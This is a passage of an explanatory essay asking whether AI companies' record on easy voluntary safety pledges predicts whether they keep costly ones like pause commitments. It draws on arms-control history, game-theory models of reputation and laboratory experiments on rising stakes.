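# Does early compliance with low-stakes AI commitments predict behavior when the stakes rise?

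## The claim, its versions and what would test it

Since 2023, AI companies have made voluntary safety promises to governments and the public. Most are easy to keep, such as publishing a report, saying who tested a model, or letting a government institute examine it before release. A few are hard to keep, above all the promise to stop building or releasing a model that the company cannot make safe. Larger agreements may follow. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Critics of weak enforcement think such agreements are already at risk, because companies and governments are breaking small promises and nobody penalizes them.

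On 29 August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers raised this worry when they accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the laboratory's chief executive, they wrote that this "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked how anyone could expect others to take such commitments seriously if industry leaders treat them as optional. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

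Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint in April 2026 about Anthropic, which had just dropped its promise to hold back models it could not make safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave the company credit for being open about the change. He still thought it had broken promises that people relied on and had made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between labs and governments.

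The two complaints sound alike but concern very different promises. Keeping its promise would have taken Google some paperwork and perhaps a few weeks, while Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping its own. Only the lawmakers argue that a small breach points to larger ones.

### Two meanings of "stakes"

"Stakes" can mean how much the promiser gives up by keeping a promise, or how much a breach harms everyone else. The two often rise together, but not always. A country gives up almost nothing by telling a neighbour about a military exercise, yet failing to do so could frighten the neighbour into mobilising. A company that halts training while equally capable rivals continue gives up a lot and may make the world only slightly safer.

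Here "stakes" always has the first meaning, which is how much the promiser must give up to keep a commitment. The more it must give up, the greater the temptation to break the promise. The main disagreement is over how much of the actor's behavior that temptation explains without considering the actor's past.

One document can contain both low-stakes and high-stakes commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the pledges that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, which they could do in a few honest sentences. They also commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

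### Three versions and a rival

People who warn about precedents usually have several claims in mind at once.

On the signal version, early conduct reveals what sort of actor one is dealing with. Companies and governments differ in how seriously they take their word, and outsiders cannot see the difference until a promise is tested. Mowshowitz applies this reasoning when he writes that if Anthropic's reversal was inevitable, readers should expect the same people to betray them again. How others respond to the breach makes no difference on this account, since a fine does not make an unreliable company reliable. But if a promise is so easy to keep that everyone keeps it, keeping it reveals nothing, so early compliance should count for much less than an early breach.

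In the license version, an unpunished breach leads to a bigger one because the actor learns that breaches have no consequences. PauseAI comes close to this claim in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* when it calls the Gemini release a dangerous precedent for future models, which would include Google's own. If this version is right, later behavior depends on how others respond to the breach, and a prompt penalty should make further breaches less likely.

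In the spread version, other actors see a breach go unpunished and then break their own promises, or refuse to enter later agreements because they no longer expect anyone to honour them. The lawmakers had this in mind when they asked about others. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's retreat to leave others less willing to make sacrifices. PauseAI argues that holding Google to account would also protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make it easier to pass AI regulation.

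The incentives view opposes all of these, holding that behavior depends on what a company stands to gain or lose at the time and that the early record adds little. Mowshowitz quotes a blunt version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and long-standing critic of the AI labs. As far as Yudkowsky could recall, AI companies that promise an expensive safety measure later renege "as soon as the bill comes due", with a single exception. If that is right, a record of keeping easy promises is nearly useless for predicting whether a company will keep hard ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, made the related point to Anthropic's staff that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when the environment is unfavourable, and not only when it is easy to make.

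The four positions predict different things.

| | After early compliance | After a punished breach | After a tolerated breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal version | The same actor is likelier to keep costly promises | The same actor is likelier to break costly promises | As after a punished breach |
| License version | No particular prediction | The same actor is no likelier to commit a larger breach, and may be less likely | The same actor is likelier to commit a larger breach |
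| Spread version | Others gain no new reason to breach | Others keep their promises and go on signing new ones | Others breach, or refuse later agreements |
| Incentives view | Little to learn about costly promises | Later conduct changes only if the penalty would apply again | No larger breach unless the larger breach pays by itself |

Comparing punished and unpunished breaches can help distinguish the signal version from the license version. If actors who got away with a small breach later behave no worse than actors who were punished for one, that would count against the license version but not the signal version. Yudkowsky's observation does little to distinguish the signal version from the incentives view, because companies might all renege under pressure either because of their incentives or because they are all untrustworthy. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing actors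 with different early records who later face the same pressure.

License and incentives are less distinct than they appear in the table. A company that sees a government tolerate one broken pledge may reasonably expect a smaller penalty for the next, and that expectation is itself an incentive. Telling the two apart requires cases where everyone knows the penalty for the later breach in advance. In those cases, the earlier tolerance should still affect behavior under the license version but not under the incentives view.

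### The vocabulary of arms control

Much of the older evidence comes from arms control agreements between states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes arms control as diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons. Its most formal instrument is the treaty, a written agreement that binds member states under international law. New START, for example, limited American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026.

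Verification is how the parties check on one another, using satellites and inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. A violation is a breach of something the treaty requires. A tolerated violation is one that the other parties know about and do not penalize.

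States also take more modest steps, known as confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust without limiting any weapon. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists Cold War examples such as crisis hotlines, invitations to observe military exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements. The paper came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held to find equivalents for AI. One measure it proposes is the system card, a document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it was tested. Such measures are often voluntary and easy to drop, but they can start small and grow into formal rules, which is a large part of their appeal where trust is low. The critics worry that the reverse could happen with AI, and that breaking small promises might make a treaty harder to reach.

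### Who has promised what on AI

Companies made the first large set of pledges to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to publicly reporting the models' limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that voluntary measures carry no penalties and that nobody set up a way to monitor these.

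The Seoul commitments came next. Sixteen companies signed at first, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty. Each signer promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how it will test its strongest models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. A framework typically names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if those safeguards are not ready. The company writes the framework itself, sets the thresholds (with outside advice, if it follows the Seoul text) and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

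The newest American pledge is a one-page accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls and outside auditing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

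One episode in AI already looks like a tolerated violation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI safety institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered by praising the new voluntary ones from Seoul (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The developers may have been slow rather than unwilling, so it is debatable whether this was a violation, but the government's response did not penalize them.

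### Why the claim is hard to test

The ideal test would take two similar actors that had committed the same small breach, punish only one, and compare how they behaved when a promise that was harder to keep came due. Laboratory experiments can approximate this with small sums of money. The historical record contains nothing close to such a test, and it is misleading in at least three ways.

Researchers can count only detected breaches, so in arms control they record a well-hidden violation as compliance. If a state cheats secretly for years and is then caught in a large violation, its record will make early compliance look like a worse predictor than it is. Detection can also make early behavior look like a better predictor than it is, because a state caught once attracts closer scrutiny, which exposes more of its later breaches.

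Mistakes in assessing AI pledges are often failures to detect compliance. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies had published, and gave a zero where they found no adequate evidence. Eleven of sixteen companies got zero for protecting their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Some of them may guard those files well and prefer not to say how. Even when an act is fully visible, it can be hard to tell whether it breaks a pledge. Google denied any breach, and Anthropic's policy had always allowed the company to revise it.

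A second difficulty is that actors choose which promises to make. A state that signs a ban on a weapon it never wanted will comply perfectly, but that is no evidence of how it would treat a ban on a weapon it did want. Wang and colleagues face this problem with the White House pledges, since public information does not show whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway. The problem gets worse as promises become harder to keep, because an actor that expects to break a demanding promise can decline to make it or can include an exit clause. The demanding promises that do get made therefore come mostly from unrepresentative actors, those that meant to keep them or did not foresee how hard that would be.

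Governments do not choose at random which breaches to punish, either. They tend to let trivial ones go. If most tolerated breaches were trivial, the fact that few led to anything worse is weak evidence against the license version. But sometimes a government tolerates a serious breach because the violator is too powerful to confront or because the agreement is already failing. Larger breaches may then follow for those same reasons, and a researcher who compares punished with tolerated cases will attribute them to the tolerance.

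### How far companies resemble states

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, give three reasons for caution about comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital. And AI changes so quickly that it may have moved on before negotiators finish.

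Another difference probably matters more for the license version. A party to an arms treaty can answer a violation by suspending its own compliance, and both sides know it. A government that receives a company's pledge usually has no matching promise to withdraw, but it can pass a law, a power no state has over another. Weak enforcement is therefore easier to fix for AI pledges than for treaties, if the government wants to fix it.

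Pressure from rivals, on the other hand, works in much the same way in AI as in an arms race. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the 2026 change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a defence minister could make a similar argument.

The comparison with arms control is closest for commitments that are easy to keep. Shoker and colleagues note that either AI labs or governments can carry out confidence-building measures, and a late system card is fairly similar to late notice of a military exercise. The comparison is loosest for commitments that are hard to keep, because arms treaties mostly limit objects that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent yet for AI, because nobody can point a detector at a model, as experts did at the SS-20 missile, and get a reading that both sides accept.

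## What game theory predicts about cheap promises and tolerated breaches

Game theory studies what people, companies or states will do when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. It can identify the conditions under which early compliance would carry information or a tolerated breach would do damage, but it cannot predict how a particular company will behave. Most of the relevant models depend on uncertainty. In the signal version, observers are unsure what kind of actor made the promise, while in the license and spread versions, actors are unsure how the enforcer will respond.

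### The opportunist who waits

Until the early 1980s, economists had trouble explaining why anyone would build a reputation. Reinhard Selten showed the problem in 1978 with a chain store that faces a challenger in each of a series of towns. A price war is worth fighting only if it scares off later challengers. In the last town there are none left to scare, so everyone expects the store to give way there. Fighting in the second-to-last town can't change that expectation, so the store gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this reasoning fails if challengers think there is even a slight chance that the store likes fighting. An ordinary store then gains by fighting early to keep that belief alive.

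Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applies similar reasoning to trust. In its model, one party must repeatedly decide whether to rely on another whose motives it does not know. The other party may be reliable or an opportunist that cheats whenever it would gain from cheating. Because an opportunist would say the same things as a reliable partner, only its actions can show which it is. The amount at stake changes from round to round.

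An opportunist that cheats when little is at stake gains little and loses the trust it would need to cheat when more is at stake. So it behaves well, and trust in it holds or grows. Eventually, cheating in a single round brings more than its reputation could still earn, and the opportunist cheats, which Sobel calls cashing in. Downs and Jones (2002) point out in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a player in this position never complies all of the time, as long as its partner cannot fully see how the player's payoffs change.

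Reliable actors and opportunists should therefore both be expected to keep small promises. The opportunists' breach comes without warning when the stakes rise.

In any given round the opportunist's choice comes down to one comparison. It keeps a promise if

cost of keeping it < discount × added chance of later trust × later gain.

The discount is how much one unit of future gain is worth today. Suppose that keeping the promise means giving up 1 unit now, that doing so raises the chance of later trust by 10 percentage points, that this trust would be worth 20, and that the discount is 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so the opportunist complies. It would break a promise that meant giving up 2. If the later trust were worth 40, however, it would keep promises that meant giving up as much as 3.6. Opportunists behave better the more they stand to gain later,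 which is a problem for anyone hoping to use small promises as a test before a large agreement.

### What a kept promise is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much observers should learn. If 100 of 200 companies are reliable and the other 100 are opportunists, the prior probability that any one company is reliable is 0.5. Suppose reliable companies keep a pledge 90% of the time and otherwise fail through disorganization or bad luck. If opportunists also keep it 90% of the time, 90 companies of each kind comply and 10 of each kind do not. An observer who sees a company comply or fail therefore learns nothing about whether it is reliable, and should stay at 0.5.

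Now suppose opportunists keep the pledge only 20% of the time. Of the 110 companies that comply, 90 are reliable, so compliance raises the estimate to about 0.82. Of the 90 that do not, 10 are reliable, so a breach lowers the estimate to about 0.11.

Breaking a very easy promise reveals more about a company than keeping it. Suppose reliable companies keep such a promise 99% of the time and opportunists 90%. Compliance then raises the estimated probability that a company is reliable only from 0.5 to 0.52, while a breach lowers it to 0.09. This is the strongest argument for taking small breaches seriously even though small acts of compliance mean little. It depends on reliable companies almost never slipping. In the example where both types keep the promise 90% of the time, a breach doesn't change the estimate.

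So far the share of opportunists who comply has been fixed, but it should depend on what they gain by complying. Suppose the chance of later trust equals the observer's estimate of the probability that the company is reliable, with the later gain still 20 and the discount still 0.9. If few opportunists kept a pledge that cost 1, keeping it would earn a lot of trust, so more of them would keep it. As more did, keeping it would earn less trust, until an opportunist did equally well by keeping or breaking the pledge. The table gives this stopping point for pledges of different cost, assuming that reliable companies keep each pledge 90% of the time.

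| Cost of keeping the pledge | Opportunists who keep it | Estimate after compliance | Estimate after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.10 |

In this example, compliance with the cheapest pledge is almost worthless as evidence, and even a breach is weak evidence. Compliance starts to distinguish well between companies only when the pledge costs about half of what later trust is worth. The example somewhat overstates how informative the costly pledges are, because even well-meaning companies will in reality break a pledge if keeping it costs enough.

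A promise can also become harder or easier to keep after somebody makes it. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) models a borrower who pledges an asset against a loan. If the asset's price then falls, defaulting and giving up the asset becomes more attractive, so a borrower who repays anyway signals honesty. Repaying while the asset is worth more than the debt signals very little. By the same reasoning, whether an AI company keeps its promise to publish test results is most informative when the results are embarrassing or a rival is about to release a competing model. A researcher who wants evidence from low-stakes commitments should probably look only at those moments.

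### Starting small

Sobel's opportunist hides its motives while the stakes are low. Other economists have asked whether a cautious partner can get an opportunist to cheat early, when it can do little harm.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to pay first. If they split the gift into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) formally models such a partnership. Both sides are unsure of each other, they jointly choose how much is at stake in each period, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. The partners begin with little at stake and increase it over time. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that good and bad types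 separate quickly in the equilibria that serve the partners best. It also finds that two good partners can start cooperating however pessimistic they are at first.

Whether an opportunist betrays early, as it does here, or waits, as Sobel's does, depends largely on how fast the stakes rise. Ignoring what it earns by cooperating in the meantime, suppose it could gain 10 by betraying now or 11 by betraying next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, next period's 11 is worth 9.9 today, so it betrays now. If the stakes jumped to 15, the later gain would be worth 13.5 today, so it would wait. Gradual increases therefore expose opportunists early, while a sudden jump gives them a reason to cooperate until the stakes rise. Going from publishing a safety report to halting a training run is a very large jump, with few promises of intermediate stakes in between.

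A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives arms reductions as an example of starting small. If two countries made a single huge agreement and one cheated, the result would be disastrous for the one that complied, so countries usually proceed in phases.

Trial runs can also test ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models buyers who place a small trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large one. Early compliance may likewise be informative about ability, even if every actor means well. A developer that has never managed to test a model for dangerous abilities on time will find it hard to keep a promise that depends on the results of those tests.

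In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) asks when a state can reassure a suspicious rival by making a sacrifice. His main result is that reassurance works if trustworthy actors will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 10 to a trustworthy state and 4 to an untrustworthy one. Both would make a gesture that sacrifices 3, so it would reassure nobody. Only the trustworthy state would sacrifice 6, and neither would sacrifice 12. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe useful signals as sacrifices large enough to be credible but not too large to risk. They also report the objection of offensive realists, who argue that states must always assume the worst about one another and so cannot risk such gestures.

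Kydd's condition may fail where good behavior earns a large reward that anyone can exploit. For example, if companies that publish careful safety reports can expect lighter regulation, and untrustworthy companies would gain more from it than trustworthy ones, then untrustworthy companies have the stronger incentive to publish the reports.

### What a tolerated breach teaches

In all of these models, a breach can be informative even without a penalty, which fits the signal version. The license and spread versions require someone to learn something about the enforcer.

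Schelling described the danger in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. He wades about, goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami tactics, because the violator takes what it wants one thin slice at a time. If the other side loses 1 from each slice and 3 from a confrontation, confronting the violator over any single slice is a mistake, but it loses 10 if it tolerates ten of them.

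One solution is for the enforcer to care about its own reputation. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) returned to the chain-store problem and found that fighting early challengers at a loss can be rational because it deters others. A regulator that spends more on punishing a trivial breach than the breach was worth may be doing so for the same reason. This is the strongest theoretical support for the spread version, since the benefit of punishment comes from its effect on everyone who is watching.

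Building a reputation is worthwhile only if observers are unsure how a player will behave. When everybody already knows that an enforcer will do nothing, they learn nothing new from another tolerated breach. The 2023 White House pledges carried no penalties, so companies that broke them without consequences learned little about the government beyond what was clear from the text. They may have learned more about journalists, customers and their own staff, who were free to react in ways nobody could predict. If a government later passes a law with fines, it creates a different game, so its tolerance of broken voluntary pledges is weak evidence of how it will enforce the law.

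Punishment is harder when nobody can be sure whether a breach occurred. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose members have agreed to produce less to keep the price up. No firm can see what the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms pick a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

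The threat of a price war deters cheating if the extra profit from cheating is smaller than the added risk of a war multiplied by its cost. Suppose cheating earns a firm an extra 3 and raises the chance of a price war from 10% to 30%. If the war would cost the firm 20, the added expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the firm holds back. If the war would cost only 10, the added expected loss is 2, so the firm cheats.

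In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, but they fight anyway, because if they let it pass, the next firm tempted to cheat would expect to be excused too. So an enforcer that forgives every ambiguous breach removes the reason to comply, even if every breach it forgives was innocent.

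Later work suggests that punishing every suspected breach is not the best policy. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), an economist's note, quotes David Pearce on research he did with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti into the best possible arrangement for such a cartel. They found that keeping the harshest punishment for the strongest evidence works better than punishing more mildly over a wider range of evidence, because the wider range is worse at distinguishing good behavior from bad. An enforcer with a severe penalty in reserve can therefore let many doubtful cases go, but enforcers of voluntary AI pledges seldom have such a penalty.

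### Managers and enforcers

Political scientists and lawyers have argued over the same question about treaties. The managerial school holds that most breaches are problems to solve together and that punishing them usually does little good. The enforcement school replies that this is true only of agreements that require little.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the managerial case that governments tend to comply with treaties by default. Negotiation has already fitted the treaty to their interests, officials follow rules routinely, and anyone inside a government who wants to break a treaty openly has a lot of persuading to do. When states fall short, it is usually because the text is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or the changes take time.

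One of their examples is a low-stakes commitment in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to report each year how much of certain chemicals they consumed, but four years later only about half had fully done so. Most of the others were developing countries, and an expert group found that they lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the figures. In the terms of the earlier example, reliable states missed reports about as often as other states did, so a missing report was weak evidence of a state's intentions. The largest AI companies can hardly claim to lack the means to write a report, although they do dispute what their pledges require.

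Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police mostly leave them alone. The aim is to keep violations within acceptable bounds, which are tighter where others depend heavily on compliance. States responded severely to suspected breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but tolerated late paperwork, unless a treaty could not function without it.

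Chayes and Chayes expect most states to keep complying even when a fair number do not, because they still gain more from the agreement than they give up by complying. But they allow that the agreement might collapse once enough members have defected or a major one has committed an egregious breach. When members of the treaty on trade in endangered species voted in 1989 to ban commercial trade in ivory, the rules entitled Japan to opt out. The United States and several European countries pressed it hard not to, because the ban would have had little effect without such a large trader. If this is right, an enforcer should worry less about the size of a breach than about who commits it. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a breach by one of them would be more like Japan opting out of the ivory ban than a small country failing to file a report.

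The managerial school also favours starting with easy obligations and raising them later. Its favourite example of success is the ozone treaties. A 1985 convention required little beyond cooperation on research, the 1987 Montreal Protocol required consumption of the main chemicals to fall by half, and by 1990 the parties had agreed on a complete phase-out.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.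 She misses that the orchestras with less rehearsal time have switched to easier pieces.

States likewise choose which treaties they sign. Downs and colleagues emphasize an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with shallow agreements is no evidence of compliance with deep ones.

They show why with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, both countries benefit more from the agreement, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. If one side cheats, the other abandons the deal for a while. This punishment has to last long enough to wipe out what the cheater gained, but it need not match the offence or the harm done. For a cut of 5%, two periods are enough. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, up to a limit of 37.19% when the punishment lasts forever.

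They also read the ozone case differently. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which suggests that the treaty partly recorded what states already meant to do. In arms control, they note that SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. World trade is their example of an agreement whose demands did grow, and its enforcement grew too. Under the old trade rules, members had authorised retaliation only once. When members created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s and took on much more demanding obligations, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

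Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes credit how easily port authorities could check for a tank. Downs and colleagues add that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. The improvement seems to have depended on both easy detection and the threat of a penalty, and most AI pledges have lacked both.

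The enforcement school also has trouble explaining the treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s that cut missiles and conventional forces deeply but contained no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was by then becoming a different kind of state, so the cuts may have been less of a departure than they looked. They also concede that new technology, shifting prices, political transitions and changing ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined, which supports the incentives view more than it supports either school.

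Work on domestic regulation suggests that an enforcer can combine punishment with forgiveness. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* describes a game between regulators and companies in which cooperation requires suitable sanctions, an enforcer willing to forgive, and companies that care enough about future encounters to pass up a short-term gain. A company that believes it is near the end of a race to build a decisive technology might not care about future encounters at all.

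### One reputation or several

All of this leaves open how well a breach of one commitment predicts breaches of others. For example, a company that is careless about publishing reports may or may not be careless about dangerous models.

Downs and Jones argue that actors have several reputations. Their example is a teenager hired to build a website who turns out to be hopeless at programming. An employer who has just met him might also decide not to let him look after the house for two months, but one who has known him since childhood and seen him do other jobs faithfully would conclude only that he cannot program. Similarly, they write, UN officials knew the United States as a country that fell behind on its dues, while European governments knew it as one that paid its NATO bills, and neither group cared much about its average record.

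On this account, a breach of one agreement should change expectations about another only if two conditions hold. The same kinds of shock must increase the burden of complying with both, and the violator must value the second agreement no more than the one it broke. So when a state drops a treaty it hardly cares about, others should not change their expectations about a treaty it cares about a great deal.

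AI commitments meet the first condition, because publishing a safety report on time and holding back a dangerous model both become harder when a rival is about to release something. The second condition is doubtful. A company might regard reports as paperwork but a pause as necessary to prevent a catastrophe, in which case a late report would reveal little about how it would treat a promise to pause. Outsiders cannot easily check which promises a company values, and every company has reason to say that it values the important ones.

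Downs and Jones make an exception for new states. A new state has not had time to earn separate reputations, so others draw broader conclusions from whatever it does and test it on modest agreements before they risk anything serious. AI companies have had only a few years to keep or break promises to governments, so they are closer to new states than to established ones.

Andrew Guzman, a scholar of international law, has defended the broader view of reputation. According to Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, he compares a breach to a stone thrown into a lake, with ripples that weaken with distance but still reach other fields. Brewster doubts that a breach always affects reputation in other fields. If a green party wins an election, for example, other countries may expect the new government to keep environmental treaties more faithfully and trade treaties less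 so. She also doubts that punishment by reputation works when everyone needs the violator inside the agreement. Shutting a polluter out of the next climate treaty could hurt the climate more than the original breach did, and shutting a leading AI developer out of a safety accord could likewise hurt safety more than the developer's breach did.

Her other objection is that the governments that make a country's decisions eventually leave office, so it is unclear whose reputation is at stake. A president near the end of a term has less reason to protect the country's name, and foreign observers have less reason to judge the next president by what the last one did. Companies change leaders too, though not on a fixed schedule. Where a founder is still in charge, a company's early record should be a better guide than the record of a government that has since lost an election.

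## Laboratory experiments on rising stakes and small transgressions

Game theory shows that opportunists might keep small promises so that they can later break a large one, but not how many people would do so. Experimenters can find out by setting the stakes, randomly assigning people to different sequences, and watching the same person choose twice. If early cooperation goes with later cooperation, the reason may be that some people are more cooperative than others, as the signal version assumes, or that early success changes how people behave later, however cooperative they were to begin with.

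### Early cooperators when the stakes rise

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, paid 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin to play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players could defect by taking some points or cooperate by giving their partner three times as many. A computer divided 10 points at random between the two stages. If it assigned 1 point to the first stage, a player chose between taking 1 and giving 3 in that stage, then between taking 9 and giving 27 in the second. Players repeated this with a new partner each round for 20 rounds, making 1,100 two-stage games in all.

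When the stakes rose ninefold in this way, 78% of players cooperated in the first stage and 8% in the second. Even if everyone who cooperated late had also cooperated early, about nine in ten early cooperators defected once most of the money was at stake. Some would have defected anyway, because players have no future dealings to protect in the last stage. With equal stakes in both stages, cooperation still fell from 42% to 14%. Moving money into the second stage mainly raised early cooperation, from 42% to 78%, much as Sobel's model of the patient opportunist would predict. It reduced late cooperation only a little, from 14% to 8%.

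Early cooperation predicted later behavior better when it cost more. In games where the first stage held most of the money, pairs who both cooperated at that stage rarely defected later. But only about one player in six cooperated in those games, and the later choice involved less money, so the results cannot show whether people would keep costly promises.

The published counts also show how individuals behaved in the 894 games with something at stake in both stages.

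| What happened in the first stage | Players who cooperated in the second |
|---|---|
| Player and partner both cooperated | 131 of 464 (28%) |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 47 of 319 (15%) |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 44 of 319 (14%) |
| Player and partner both defected | 128 of 686 (19%) |

Early cooperators were twice as likely as early defectors to cooperate later if their partner had also cooperated, but no more likely if their partner had defected. These figures combine games with very different stakes, which probably hides some of the connection between a person's early and late choices. For instance, of the 128 players who cooperated after mutual defection, 90 did so when the second stage held only 10% or 20% of the money. Even so, people's later choices seem to have depended on how their partner treated them, and not only on a fixed character.

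These results also support the incentives view. First-stage cooperation ranged from 16% to 78% depending on how the computer divided the money, and that difference is far larger than any in the table. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) found a similar effect among people who played only once and so had no record. It compared four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation went from 23% to 60%, and players correctly expected others to cooperate more.

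A player who cooperates early and defects late may have planned this from the start or changed her mind. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, came closer to observing such plans. They had 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz play a game in which a sender chooses how far to trust a receiver, who then either returns the trust or betrays it. In the baseline version, returning low trust earned the receiver 22 points and betraying it earned 42. With high trust the figures were 42 and 80, so returning high trust meant giving up 38 points, compared with 20 for low trust. After each round the pair had a 75% chance of playing another. The senders knew that one receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, but they could not tell which one.

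Once the students had some practice, human receivers returned low trust in the first round 59% of the time and high trust 24% of the time. Senders knew nothing about their partners yet, so the receivers who received high trust were probably similar to those who received low trust. If so, at least three in five of the people who returned low trust would have betrayed high trust. Many receivers said afterwards that they had imitated the trustworthy computer in the hope of being trusted with more.

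The size of this gap is uncertain because only 9% of senders in the baseline version offered high trust straight away, so the 24% figure is based on relatively few cases. In another version, Kartal and colleagues paid senders less when trust succeeded but kept the receivers' payoffs the same. Receivers in that version returned low trust 67% of the time and high trust 52% of the time. The share of opportunists evidently varies between settings, even when the temptation is the same.

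Early behavior predicts later behavior better when circumstances stay similar. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) followed 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages as they contributed to a common pot over ten rounds, in anonymous groups of five. People soon settled into giving a lot or a little and rarely switched, and the researchers could identify high contributors early with good accuracy. Because the groups stayed together, it is hard to tell how much of this persistence came from a person's character and how much from their group. The study tracked steady behavior over time, which is easier to predict than a person's response to a much larger temptation.

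### What the sequence does by itself

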